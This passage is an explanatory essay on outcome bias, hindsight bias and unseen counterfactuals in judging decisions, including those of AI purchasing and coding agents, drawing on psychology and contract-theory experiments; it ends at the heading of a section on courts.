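# Judging AI decisions by their results: outcome bias and unseen alternatives

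## How can a good decision have a bad result?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. Psychologists demonstrated it in the 1980s with stories about surgeons and gamblers. It matters to people who evaluate, train or oversee AI systems because those systems increasingly make choices on someone else's behalf. These people also face a difficulty unrelated to psychology, which is that they can see what the chosen option produced but not what the other options would have produced.

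Suppose a company uses an AI purchasing agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as calling software tools, to complete a task. The agent has to order a part from one of two suppliers, who charge the same price for it. Supplier A delivers on time in 90% of orders and supplier B in 70%. The agent has both figures, and the suppliers are otherwise equal for this order. It picks A, and A delivers late.

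On these facts, the agent chose well. Buying from A carried a 10% risk of delay, and buying from B carried a 30% risk. Over 1,000 such orders, a company that always bought from A could expect about 100 late deliveries, compared with about 300 if it always bought from B. Given what the agent knew, no way of choosing between them would do better than always buying from A. Whenever the best available option carries some risk, good decisions will have bad results at a fairly predictable rate.

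### Decision quality

Decision quality means how good a choice was given the options and information available at the time. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Poker players follow the same rule. According to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation managers, they treat the play with the highest chance of winning as the correct one, even if that chance is only 51%, and they criticize judging a hand by who won it as "resulting".

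Under this definition, a choice can look careful and still be bad. If the agent had ignored a third supplier with a 99% record at the same price, picking A would have been a mistake whether or not A delivered on time. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) counts considering significant alternatives as part of good judgment. It also warns against equating good judgment with following procedure, since a well-documented approval can rest on poor evidence.

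Since decisions and results can each be good or bad, there are four combinations. The statistician Mark Otto names each one in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), and the supplier example gives a frequency for each.

| | Delivery on time | Delivery late |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A (good decision)** | "Deserved win": 90% of orders from A | "Bad beat": 10% of orders from A |
| **Agent picks B (bad decision)** | "Dumb luck": 70% of orders from B | "Just deserts": 30% of orders from B |

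Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the reward arrives before anyone notices the flaw in the process. The example supports his view, because B is plainly the worse choice but still works out seven times in ten. A manager who investigated only the late deliveries would miss most of the bad decisions.

### Judging before and after

An ex ante judgment of a decision comes before the result is known, and an ex post judgment comes after. Otto explains the gap between them with two ways of drawing a line through data that arrive over time. A forecast uses only the data up to the present, so when the series jumps to a new level, the forecast stays near the old level for a few periods. A smoothed estimate also uses the later data, so it rises gradually through the jump, as if the jump had been expected. Deciders have only the forecast, but people who judge them afterwards see the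 smoothed line and can easily forget that nobody had it at the time.

Knowing the result can distort a judgment made afterward in two ways. The first is outcome bias. Suppose the company's purchasing manager reviews the late order and accepts the 90% and 70% figures, but still rates the choice of A lower than she would have if the part had arrived on time. To isolate this bias, Baron and Hershey told people everything relevant that the decider knew, including the probabilities, and varied only the result. People rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in their first experiment whether results should count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven showed the bias too.

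If the manager can no longer see the figures, she has to recall how reliable A had seemed, and after the late delivery she may remember a supplier that was always a bit shaky. This tendency to see a known result as more predictable than it was is called hindsight bias. It changes what the judge believes about the odds, whereas outcome bias can lower the mark even when her beliefs about the odds are correct. Baron and Hershey point out that the two can combine. The manager may overestimate how foreseeable the delay was, mark the agent down for missing it, and then mark it down further because the part was late.

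The classic evidence for hindsight bias comes from Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four endings had been. One group read only the account, while other groups were also told that one of the endings had happened. English-speaking readers who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, and those told that the British had won put it at 57%. False endings also raised estimates. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those given no ending. In all 24 such comparisons, people rated an ending as more probable when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Telling people to answer as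 if they did not know the ending did not remove the effect.

Later work suggests caution about the size of this effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.17) that varied with people's familiarity with the task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. The 2021 attempt, with 890 participants in its first study, succeeded, but those from 2024 and 2025 failed. Hindsight bias therefore seems real but uneven, and it would be unwise to assume it affects any particular review of a decision.

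### The result nobody saw

Even if the manager has neither bias, she can still ask whether B would have delivered the late order on time. The answer is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different option. Nobody observed it, because the agent never ordered from B.

B's 70% record is not enough to tell whether B would have been on time for this order. If the two suppliers' delays are unrelated, the chance is 70%. If a closed port held up A's shipment and B ships through the same port, the chance may be close to zero. It could also be close to 100%, for example if A was late because a haulier that both suppliers use gave B's goods priority that week. The two reliability figures are consistent with all three cases because A is late on only a tenth of orders. B could be on time for all of those orders, or late for all of them, and still have an overall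 record of 70%.

Whether the agent chose well depends on the 90% and 70% figures it had at the time, and by those figures A was the right choice. Whether choosing A did any harm is a separate question, which depends on what would have happened with B. If B would have been late too, picking A did no harm on this order. If B would have been on time, picking A caused a delay, but it was still the right choice. In that case, the company could truthfully tell a customer both that the agent made the correct decision and that a different decision would have got the part there on Tuesday.

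There are therefore two problems, one psychological and one logical, and solving one does not solve the other. The psychological problem is that the late delivery makes the choice look worse. One remedy is to hide the result from the person judging the choice. Otto describes a circle of top poker players who did this when they discussed difficult hands. The player had to describe the situation without revealing what she did or how it turned out. A manager who reviewed orders that way could grade the choice of A correctly, but the logical problem would remain. She would know no more than before about what B would have done, so she could not calculate how the late delivery compared with the result of choosing B.

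People can rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly, even if they know what the rejected option would have paid. Baron and Hershey note that in medicine the result of the rejected option is "usually unknown", so their third experiment used gambles, where they could reveal it. In one story, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, and he will learn how the gamble comes out whichever he picks. The researchers told their 40 subjects to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble and that the man had no information beyond theirs. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

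Learning what the other option would have produced also swayed people's judgments. When the man took the sure $200, subjects rated the decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300, though he won the same amount either way. These ratings come from a small group judging invented gambles, but the test is about as well controlled as such a test can be. It suggests that a company that somehow learned B would have been on time would judge the agent more harshly, even though it had learned nothing about the quality of the agent's choice.

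### Why AI decisions raise both problems

Companies now delegate many choices like the one in the example to AI. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators that handle more supplier deals than a human team could manage, and the resulting contracts are binding. If an agent places 10,000 orders with supplier A, about 1,000 will arrive late even if every choice was good, and each late delivery could lead somebody to blame the agent or change its instructions. Over that many orders, luck averages out and A's on-time rate settles near 90%, but the record still doesn't show how supplier B would have performed on the same orders.

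Delegating a decision to an AI agent also means that no person judges the choice before its result is known. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported that business customers of Amazon's software marketplace can give an agent a budget and let it buy certain products without approval. One executive at a compliance company expected small, high-volume purchases to become fully autonomous, with people still involved in deals of seven figures and up. An Amazon vice president gave the example of an agent that builds a website and picks an outside sign-in service for it. The product manager who asked for the website may not know which service to choose. That manager will find out whether the login page works, but is unlikely to hear about the services the agent passed over.

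People who use AI agents often look at more than the results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of these, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. But 67.0% also said they check the agent's reasoning traces or logs, and 69.2% said they step in to redirect or stop it when necessary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found developers setting limits and drafting plans with an agent before it starts work, which is a kind of judgment made before the result is known.

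People who look at the process can still judge it badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This suggests that a good-looking result can stop people from examining the agent's work, which is where the evidence of decision quality lies. The experiment did not test outcome bias, because luck played no part: the code was wrong whether or not anyone noticed.

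Results can also affect an AI system's later decisions, because some agents write notes after a task and read them in later runs. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines the risk that a note written after a chance failure will lead later runs to abandon a sound choice. In the supplier example, a note advising against A would lead the agent to buy from B, which has three times the risk of delay.

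## How much do results sway people's judgment of a decision?

Results have a moderate to large effect on how people rate a decision, even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. The best-known evidence comes from a story about heart surgery that Baron and Hershey wrote for the first of their five experiments. A 55-year-old man has chest pain and has had to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

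Twenty students rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The students also read other medical stories in matched versions. Across all seven pairs, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. The gap was small (1.00 against 0.75) when the heart patient made the choice himself. It was largest, at more than a point, when a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests.

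These figures may understate the effect, because every student saw both versions of each story. Baron and Hershey had placed the versions far apart in the questionnaire, but many students said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs. Four of the eight students whom the researchers questioned afterward said that results had not influenced them, but all four had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

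### The bypass story, repeated

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided the memory problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass story. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large, and here it was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient.

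Even after a failed operation, the average rating stayed above zero, so people on the whole still leaned toward thinking surgery had been the right choice, but they disagreed with one another much more than after a success. Aiyer and colleagues also point out that neither their study nor the original had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so neither study can show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

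The replication casts some doubt on the idea that people who show outcome bias are breaking a standard they accept. Nearly all of Baron and Hershey's students said that results should not count. When Aiyer and colleagues asked their participants whether results should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average was above 4 in every group. Many people apparently think results should count, although they answered this question after rating the decision and may have been defending their ratings. Only 44 people said that results definitely or probably should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). With so few people, the size of that gap is uncertain, and the plausible range for d is 0.21 to 1.08.

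A third test, in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), varied the risk along with the result. As part of a much longer survey, 2,058 Americans read one of two versions of the bypass story. In one, the operation succeeded and its death rate was 8%. In the other, the patient died and the death rate was only 2%. The physician in the second version made the better decision, since he accepted a quarter of the risk for the same benefit, but people rated him lower on average, at 0.88 against 1.66. About four weeks later, the same people rated the same versions again, and the averages were 1.04 for the failure and 1.64 for the success.

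The lower risk may have slightly improved the rating of the physician whose patient died. He received 0.88, compared with the 0.45 that Aiyer and colleagues recorded for a failed operation with an 8% death rate, while ratings after a success were similar in the two studies. The comparison is rough because the samples and wording differed, but it suggests that people noticed the risk and that the death lowered the physician's rating more than the lower risk raised it.

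### Gambles and card decks

Readers of medical stories may suspect that a real physician would know more than the story tells. Baron and Hershey's third experiment removed that doubt by using roulette-wheel gambles. It included four choices, one of which was the man's choice between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and each choice came in four versions. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from −30 to 30.

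| Riskier option | Safer option | Took the riskier option and won | Took the riskier option and lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
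| 10% chance of $200 | $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

In three of the four rows, the average rating of the riskier choice was positive when it won and negative when it lost. Across all four, subjects rated that choice 9.91 points higher when it won. In the last two columns, they rated the safer choice 5.03 points higher when the riskier option would have lost than when it would have won. Both comparisons involved the same sums, so money the man had passed up affected the ratings about half as much as money he had won or failed to win.

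The bias was common but not universal. When subjects compared a win with a loss, they rated the win higher in 60% of pairs, the loss higher in 12%, and the two equally in the rest. For forgone results, the corresponding figures were 47% and 13%.

Baron and Hershey's last experiment compared the effect of the result with the effect of the quality of the choices. They asked 111 students in Baron's decision-making course to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card nothing. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". In one pair of versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then drew from the ordinary deck. Both draws won in one version and lost in the other.

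Whether switching was wise depends on the first card. A red card is some evidence that the mystery deck holds more red than black, so a student who had just won with it should have stayed, and a student who had just lost was right to leave. The loser therefore chose better than the winner. Participants then said whether they were more or less willing to let this student choose for them again than before they knew anything about the student. After two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. About half of each group did not change their minds.

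These answers are about whom to trust next time, which often matters more in practice than grading a past decision. In another of the experiments, 29 people predicted, from 0 to 100, how competent a physician would be at future decisions, as if prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. They were told that the physician never performed the operations and knew nothing more than they did. The researchers left out the predictions of people who thought results should count. The others still rated the physician slightly higher after a success, by 3.4 points, though in 62% of pairs they made the same prediction after a success and after a failure.

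### When money is at stake

People who give an imaginary surgeon a low mark pay nothing to do so. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested whether people would still confuse luck with merit when they had to pay to act on their judgment. They paired students, one as employer and one as worker. The employer won $6 if a die showed one of her winning numbers. She started with one, and the worker could buy her up to four more from his own $13, at 50 cents each. She saw exactly how many he bought and could then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took away.

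The employer already knew how much the worker had spent on her behalf, so the roll gave her no more information about his effort. Employers still took away about $1.50 on average after a losing roll and about $0.50 after a winning one. They punished bad luck as heavily as a 1.4-standard-deviation drop in effort. In another version, employers had to set the punishment before they learned the roll, and their punishments responded twice as strongly to effort.

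When a worker had bought fewer than four numbers, each extra dollar of punishment led him to buy 0.12 more on average in the next round. But when he had already bought all four, the punishment was misdirected, and each dollar led him to buy 0.19 fewer.

Disappointment at losing and resentment of a richer worker cannot be the main reasons employers punish workers for bad luck. Brownback and Kuhn also let outside observers pay to punish the worker. These observers had no stake in the roll and were poorer than both players whatever the result, yet they punished bad luck as heavily as the employers did.

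Luck also affects how people reward decision-makers, as in an investment experiment that Aiyer and colleagues cite. Unlike the bypass studies, it had some participants judge the decision without knowing the result. Students at a Dutch university invested up to 100 points on behalf of a partner. The gamble had a one-in-three chance of returning three and a half times the stake, and otherwise the stake was lost. The partner saw how much the student had invested and could pay them a reward. Partners who decided before learning the result paid about 19 points on average. Those who knew the result paid about 29 after a gain and 11 after a loss, so a gain raised the reward about as much as a loss lowered it.

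In a follow-up, the partners first said how much they wanted invested. They were more satisfied with an investor who ignored this request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost.

Evidence also comes from real careers, though it is harder to interpret. Brownback and Kuhn cite research finding that competent but unlucky chief executives are more likely to suffer for market shocks than incompetent but lucky ones. But a company's board rarely knows everything its chief executive knew, so it may learn something about the quality of the decisions from a bad year. Evidence from basketball is somewhat easier to interpret. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it carried little information.

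### Why results have this effect

Hindsight bias is one explanation for why results sway people's judgment. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people to trace how a bad result can lead to blame. Half of the experiments used a story about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

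People who read the second ending thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms. Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year. They also rated her as more negligent (d = 0.61) and more blameworthy (d = 0.70), and thought she deserved much more punishment (d = 1.18). The statistical analysis suggests that people inferred from the flood that it had been likely, then that she should have seen it coming, and therefore that she was to blame. Once Kneer and Skoczeń took account of perceived probability and negligence, the result had no significant further effect on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

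This kind of analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so it cannot prove that one judgment caused the next. A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the first link directly. Participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The two groups then no longer differed significantly in their probability estimates or negligence ratings, and the effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38. In this story, hindsight bias seems to account for roughly half of the effect on blame.

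That doesn't explain the other half, or Baron and Hershey's results, since they told people the probabilities from the start. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that some of their subjects may not have believed the figures. In the flood study, more than half of the people who read the expert's estimate still put the chance of a flood above 5%. Disbelief could explain part of the bias in the surgery stories, but it is a weaker explanation for the gambles, because people have little reason to doubt the stated odds on a fair roulette wheel.

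Baron and Hershey also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments it supports, as when a death on the operating table brings the risk of death to mind. They asked 41 people to rate how much various considerations mattered, such as the chance that the operation would kill the patient. When a physician had decided on surgery, people gave more weight to the arguments for it after a success than after a failure. This shift did not appear when the patient had made the decision or when the story was about a diagnostic test, although the result biased people's ratings of those decisions too. In the gambles, the shift appeared for the result the man got but not for the one he passed up. Attention can therefore explain only part of the bias.

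They mainly suggest that people overextend a useful rule of thumb. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so someone who knows little else about a decision can reasonably treat the result as a clue to whether the decision was good. People go wrong when they keep using this clue after learning everything they could infer from it. A few participants went further and treated luck as a lasting trait. One said a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

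Brownback and Kuhn found evidence for this kind of overextension. They showed outside observers one round of the game, including how many numbers the worker bought and the roll, and paid them for correctly guessing his average purchase over all rounds. The observers guessed lower after a losing roll, even though they could see how many numbers he had bought.

Suppose hard workers and lazy workers are equally common. Hard workers buy three extra numbers on average, which gives the employer four winning numbers out of six, and lazy ones buy one, which gives her two out of six. A worker buys two numbers, which both types do equally often, and the employer wins. Once he has bought two numbers, she wins on three out of six whichever type he is, so the win is no evidence of his type, and the chance that he is a hard worker should stay at 50%. Somebody who treats the win as separate evidence will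 mistakenly raise that chance to 67%, reasoning that hard workers produce wins twice as often as lazy ones.

Mistaken beliefs about the worker probably don't fully explain the punishment either. A losing roll lowered observers' guesses about his usual effort by as much as a visible drop in effort of 0.25 standard deviations would have. Yet observers who could punish him treated bad luck like a drop of 1.4 standard deviations. If people punished workers only for seeming lazy, the two figures would be similar. Some of the remaining punishment may reflect a belief that harm deserves punishment whoever is at fault. When Kneer and Skoczeń showed people a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side, about half still thought the two deserved different punishments. Most of them rated the two equally blameworthy.

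How much people punish depends on more than how they rate the decision, so the larger effects on punishment are not a reliable measure of outcome bias.

### Which remedies work

Kneer and Skoczeń tried several remedies on the flood story. The table shows how strongly the flood affected blame and punishment in each version, measured by Cohen's d.

| What participants did or read | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
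|---|---|---|
| Read one ending only | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Rated the chance of a flood before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's estimate that the chance was 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Judged the lucky and the unlucky farmer side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The other five experiments repeated these tests with a story about a man who speeds through a usually deserted intersection to test a repaired car. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the data from the two stories, the expert's estimate and the alternative ending each significantly reduced how much the result affected perceived probability, negligence, blame and punishment, though neither removed the effect on punishment.

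Asking people to estimate the probability in advance reduced the outcome's effect on punishment, but made no significant difference to its effect on negligence or blame. In the flood story, the two groups gave similar estimates before they learned the ending and different ones afterward, so writing down a number did not stop people from revising it. Reviewers who note the odds before they see a result may therefore still be biased in their final judgment. A manager might do better to show them their original figure again when they give their verdict, just as people had the expert's estimate in front of them when they judged.

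Results sway people less when they compare cases side by side, because they can see that only the result differs. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, used a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son standing next to a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. People who read only one version judged the unlucky mother more harshly, but the vast majority of those who read both thought the two mothers equally blameworthy. A reviewer usually has only one case, but she can imagine the other ending, roughly as the two-ending version of the flood story prompted people to do.

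Several other safeguards failed. Participants who agreed that results should not count were still swayed by them. Explaining the problem may not help much either, since Kneer and Skoczeń cite an earlier attempt to reduce hindsight bias by explaining it to people, which did not work. Outside observers in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment were also swayed, even though they had no stake in the result.

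Hiding the result reduces the bias, but people rarely choose to do it. In one version of their game, Brownback and Kuhn let employers decide whether to see the roll before setting the punishment. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look, although they already knew exactly how much effort the worker had made. The workers seem to have understood the bias better. When they controlled what the employer saw, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal a winning roll as a losing one, and this reduced their punishment. A company that wants reviewers to judge a decision without its result would therefore have to withhold the result rather than leave that choice to the reviewer or the person under review.

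The expert's estimate worked because participants could treat 5% as the true chance at the time of the decision. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that the estimate is so influential that the expert should be chosen with care. An expert who makes the estimate after the flood can also suffer from hindsight bias. A figure recorded before the decision is safer, such as the 90% on-time rate the purchasing agent had for supplier A when it placed the order.

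## When is a result fair evidence about the decision behind it?

A result is fair evidence about a decision when the decider knew or did something that the judge cannot see. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who has it. Only the decider has Actor Information when choosing, only the judge has Judge Information when evaluating, and both have Joint Information. The result is usually Judge Information, but it can be a clue to the Actor Information.

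A result is stronger evidence about a decision when the decider knew a lot that the judge does not. After a space shuttle accident, the public knows almost nothing about the decisions that led to it, so people can reasonably suspect that some of those decisions were bad. Results also matter more when deciders have a motive to hide what they knew.

People can also learn about the odds from a result. If supplier A's 90% on-time record rests on 100 orders, one more late delivery lowers it to 89.1%. The purchasing agent should use the new figure for its next order. The late delivery doesn't make the last order a worse decision, because the agent had only the old figure when it placed that order.

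### How much one late delivery reveals

Suppose the purchasing manager knows whether a part arrived on time, but not which supplier the agent used or why. She thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent compares the suppliers' records and always picks A, so 10% of its orders arrive late. A careless agent picks A or B at random, so 20% of its orders arrive late on average.

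Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise that belief. The manager multiplies her starting odds that the agent is careful by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the agent is careful divided by its probability if the agent is careless. A late delivery has a ratio of 10 to 20, so it turns even odds into odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that the agent is careful.

| What the manager learns | Likelihood ratio (careful : careless) | Chance that the agent is careful |
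|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 50% |
| The part was on time | 90 : 80 | 53% |
| The part was late | 10 : 20 | 33% |
| The agent picked A | 100 : 50 | 67% |
| The agent picked A, and the part was on time | 90 : 45 | 67% |
| The agent picked A, and the part was late | 10 : 5 | 67% |
| The agent picked B | 0 : 50 | 0% |

A late delivery changes her belief much more than a punctual one because it is rarer, and it takes about six punctual deliveries to offset a late one. Reacting more strongly to failure than to success is therefore not a bias in itself. Her starting belief matters too. If she had been 90% sure that the agent was careful, one late delivery would leave her 82% sure.

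Once she knows which supplier the agent used, the result no longer matters. A is late on 10% of orders whichever type of agent places them, so the chance that the agent chose carefully stays at 67% whether or not the part was late. If a reliable log also showed that the agent had compared the two records and picked A for its better one, she would know it had chosen carefully, and the delivery still wouldn't matter. Marking the agent down for a late part would then be outcome bias.

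### Paying people for their results

Economists arrived at the same test by asking how to pay a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) worked out when extra information improves on a contract that pays by results alone, a result now known as the informativeness principle. As Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state it, a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. Pay should therefore depend on a signal only if the signal helps to show what the worker did.

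Under this principle, pay can depend on things the worker can't influence. A Nobel Prize (2018) summary of this work describes a manager whose actions affect her own firm's share price but not those of other firms. Her pay should still take the other prices into account, because they help to separate her contribution from luck. The purchasing manager has the same reason to ask whether a closed port held up shipments from both suppliers. If it did, the part would have been late whichever supplier the agent picked, so the delay is not evidence about how it chose.

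Companies often ignore this principle. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often take no account of how other firms in the industry did. When oil prices rise, almost every oil company makes money, even badly run ones. The article cites research that attributes such bonuses to weak governance at companies with many scattered shareholders.

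However, an employer who cannot see effort may have a good reason to penalize bad luck. Suppose the company employs a human buyer who would give up $5 to avoid comparing suppliers. Comparing them raises the chance of on-time delivery from 80% to 90%. A bonus for on-time delivery must then be at least $50 to make the comparison worth his while, because a 10-point increase in the chance of getting $50 is worth $5. With that bonus, he compares the suppliers every time but still loses the bonus on the one order in ten that arrives late.

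The company can work out that he was careful on those orders too, so withholding the bonus punishes only bad luck. But the company still has to withhold it, or he would have no reason to be careful. *Don't punish yourself for bad luck*, a forum post about this kind of contract, points out this irony. One reply objects that real effort has more than two levels and that fuller models allow for this. If the company could see him compare the suppliers, it could pay him $5 for doing so and ignore the deliveries. This would probably save money, since most people want extra pay for accepting an uncertain income.

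This reasoning does not excuse the employers in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, who punished bad luck even though they could see the worker's effort.

### Are these effects really biases?

Some researchers think psychologists have mistaken reasonable inferences for errors. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden gives two reasons why people should often think an event was more foreseeable once they know it happened. One is that the person who made a decision usually had evidence that the person judging it lacks. A long-serving railroad employee, for example, has seen things on the track that are not in any court file. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment is some reason to think the employee's evidence pointed toward a derailment.

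Hedden's other argument applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because she may be unsure what it supports. He imagines someone who has forgotten how to write one step of a statistical formula. One version of the formula gives a person exposed to a chemical a 99.9% chance of developing a rare cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the exposed person then develops the cancer, the person using the formula should become much more confident that the first version is right. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* applies similar reasoning to people who are unsure what they themselves thought before the event.

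A short formula gives the size of the shift this second argument can justify. Suppose the judge has several possible values in mind for how likely the evidence made the event, with average *m* and variance *v* (a measure of their spread). If she trusts the evidence to be right on average, her estimate should rise from *m* to *m* + *v*/*m* once the event happens. For example, if she thinks the evidence supported either a 10% or a 30% risk of delay, and finds both equally plausible, a delay should move her estimate from 20% to 25%. If she already knows exactly what risk the evidence supported, *v* is zero and her estimate should not move.

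This makes Fischhoff's results look less unreasonable. The rise from 34% to 57% in the estimated chance of a British victory would be justified only if a reader's candidate answers had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. That is a lot of doubt, but most readers probably knew only a short account of the war. Hedden accepts that people can shift their estimates too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

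His arguments do not justify outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, where the decider had no extra evidence and the judge had nothing to interpret.

One of Baron and Hershey's experiments also roughly tests the second argument, though it was not designed to. In some versions of the surgery story, two hospital studies gave death rates of 12% and 4%, with no reason to prefer either. By the formula, a death should then raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 8% to 10%, which is a legitimate reason to think slightly less of the decision. In the other versions, the rate was known to be 8%, so a death gave no such reason. If people were making reasonable inferences, the result should have mattered more when the studies disagreed, but Baron and Hershey found no significant difference. For the heart operation, ratings fell after a death by 2.8 points when the studies disagreed and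 by 3.0 when the rate was certain, on a scale from −30 to 30. A test with 29 people could easily miss a small difference, but this one gives Hedden's argument no support.

The flood experiments are harder to interpret. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that people who raise their estimate of the risk after a flood are making a mistake by their own standards, because about four in five gave the lucky and unlucky farmers almost the same chance of a flood when judging them side by side. But a reasonable judge who raised her estimate after a flood would still give both farmers the same chance, since a flood at one of two identical farms is evidence about the risk at both. She would also stop drawing conclusions from the flood once an expert told her that the chance was 5%. The extra blame that remained after the expert's estimate is harder to defend, because differences in perceived risk or negligence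 no longer explained it.

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) offer another defense. They used a story about Peter Garmess, who hears noises upstairs when his family is away, fetches a gun and shoots at a moving shadow. Depending on the version, he kills a burglar or an innocent family friend. In a 1989 study, people rated his blame at 3.61 out of 10 when he killed the burglar and 5.78 when he killed the friend. Nobes and colleagues suggest that readers of the burglar version never consider that the visitor might be innocent, while readers of the friend version have to, and may then realize that Garmess should have shouted a warning. In their own two experiments, with 541 people in total, worse results increased blame mainly by making Garmess seem more negligent.

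Readers can reasonably learn from a result that a risk existed, but Garmess took the same risk of shooting an innocent person in both versions. If Nobes and colleagues are right, the readers who made the mistake were those who excused him because they had not noticed the risk. Reviewers could make the same mistake whenever a decision works out well. This defense also cannot explain the bypass experiments, because those stories stated the risk of death from the start.

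### Blame, punishment and compensation

Even someone who judges a decision correctly may think that an unlucky decision-maker should face worse consequences than a lucky one. Kneer and Skoczeń describe two equally careful drivers, Frank and Su. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to work without incident. If people are responsible only for what they can control, as Kant held, Frank is no more to blame than Su. Yet many philosophers have assumed that people blame Frank more, even when they compare the two directly. This conflict is known as the problem of moral luck.

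Kneer and Skoczeń think there is little to explain, because only about a quarter of their participants assigned unequal blame when they compared such cases directly. But a survey only shows how common a view is, and the majority could be wrong about what Frank deserves.

Punishment is easier to connect to results because it does more than judge a choice. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that it can also deter other people, restrain dangerous ones and rehabilitate offenders. Baron and Hershey say that punishing worse harm more severely, as a general rule, may set clearer precedents, even when everyone knows what the decider knew. Nobes and colleagues suggest that punishing accidental harm warns people not to let it happen again. In their second experiment, a worse result led directly to more punishment only when people thought Garmess had been negligent. None of these possible reasons for punishing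 people for bad results requires the decision to have been worse.

Compensation depends even more clearly on the result. A customer whose part arrives late has lost something, even if the purchasing agent chose well. The company can refund her without concluding that the agent made a mistake or changing how it picks suppliers.

### How courts deal with hindsight

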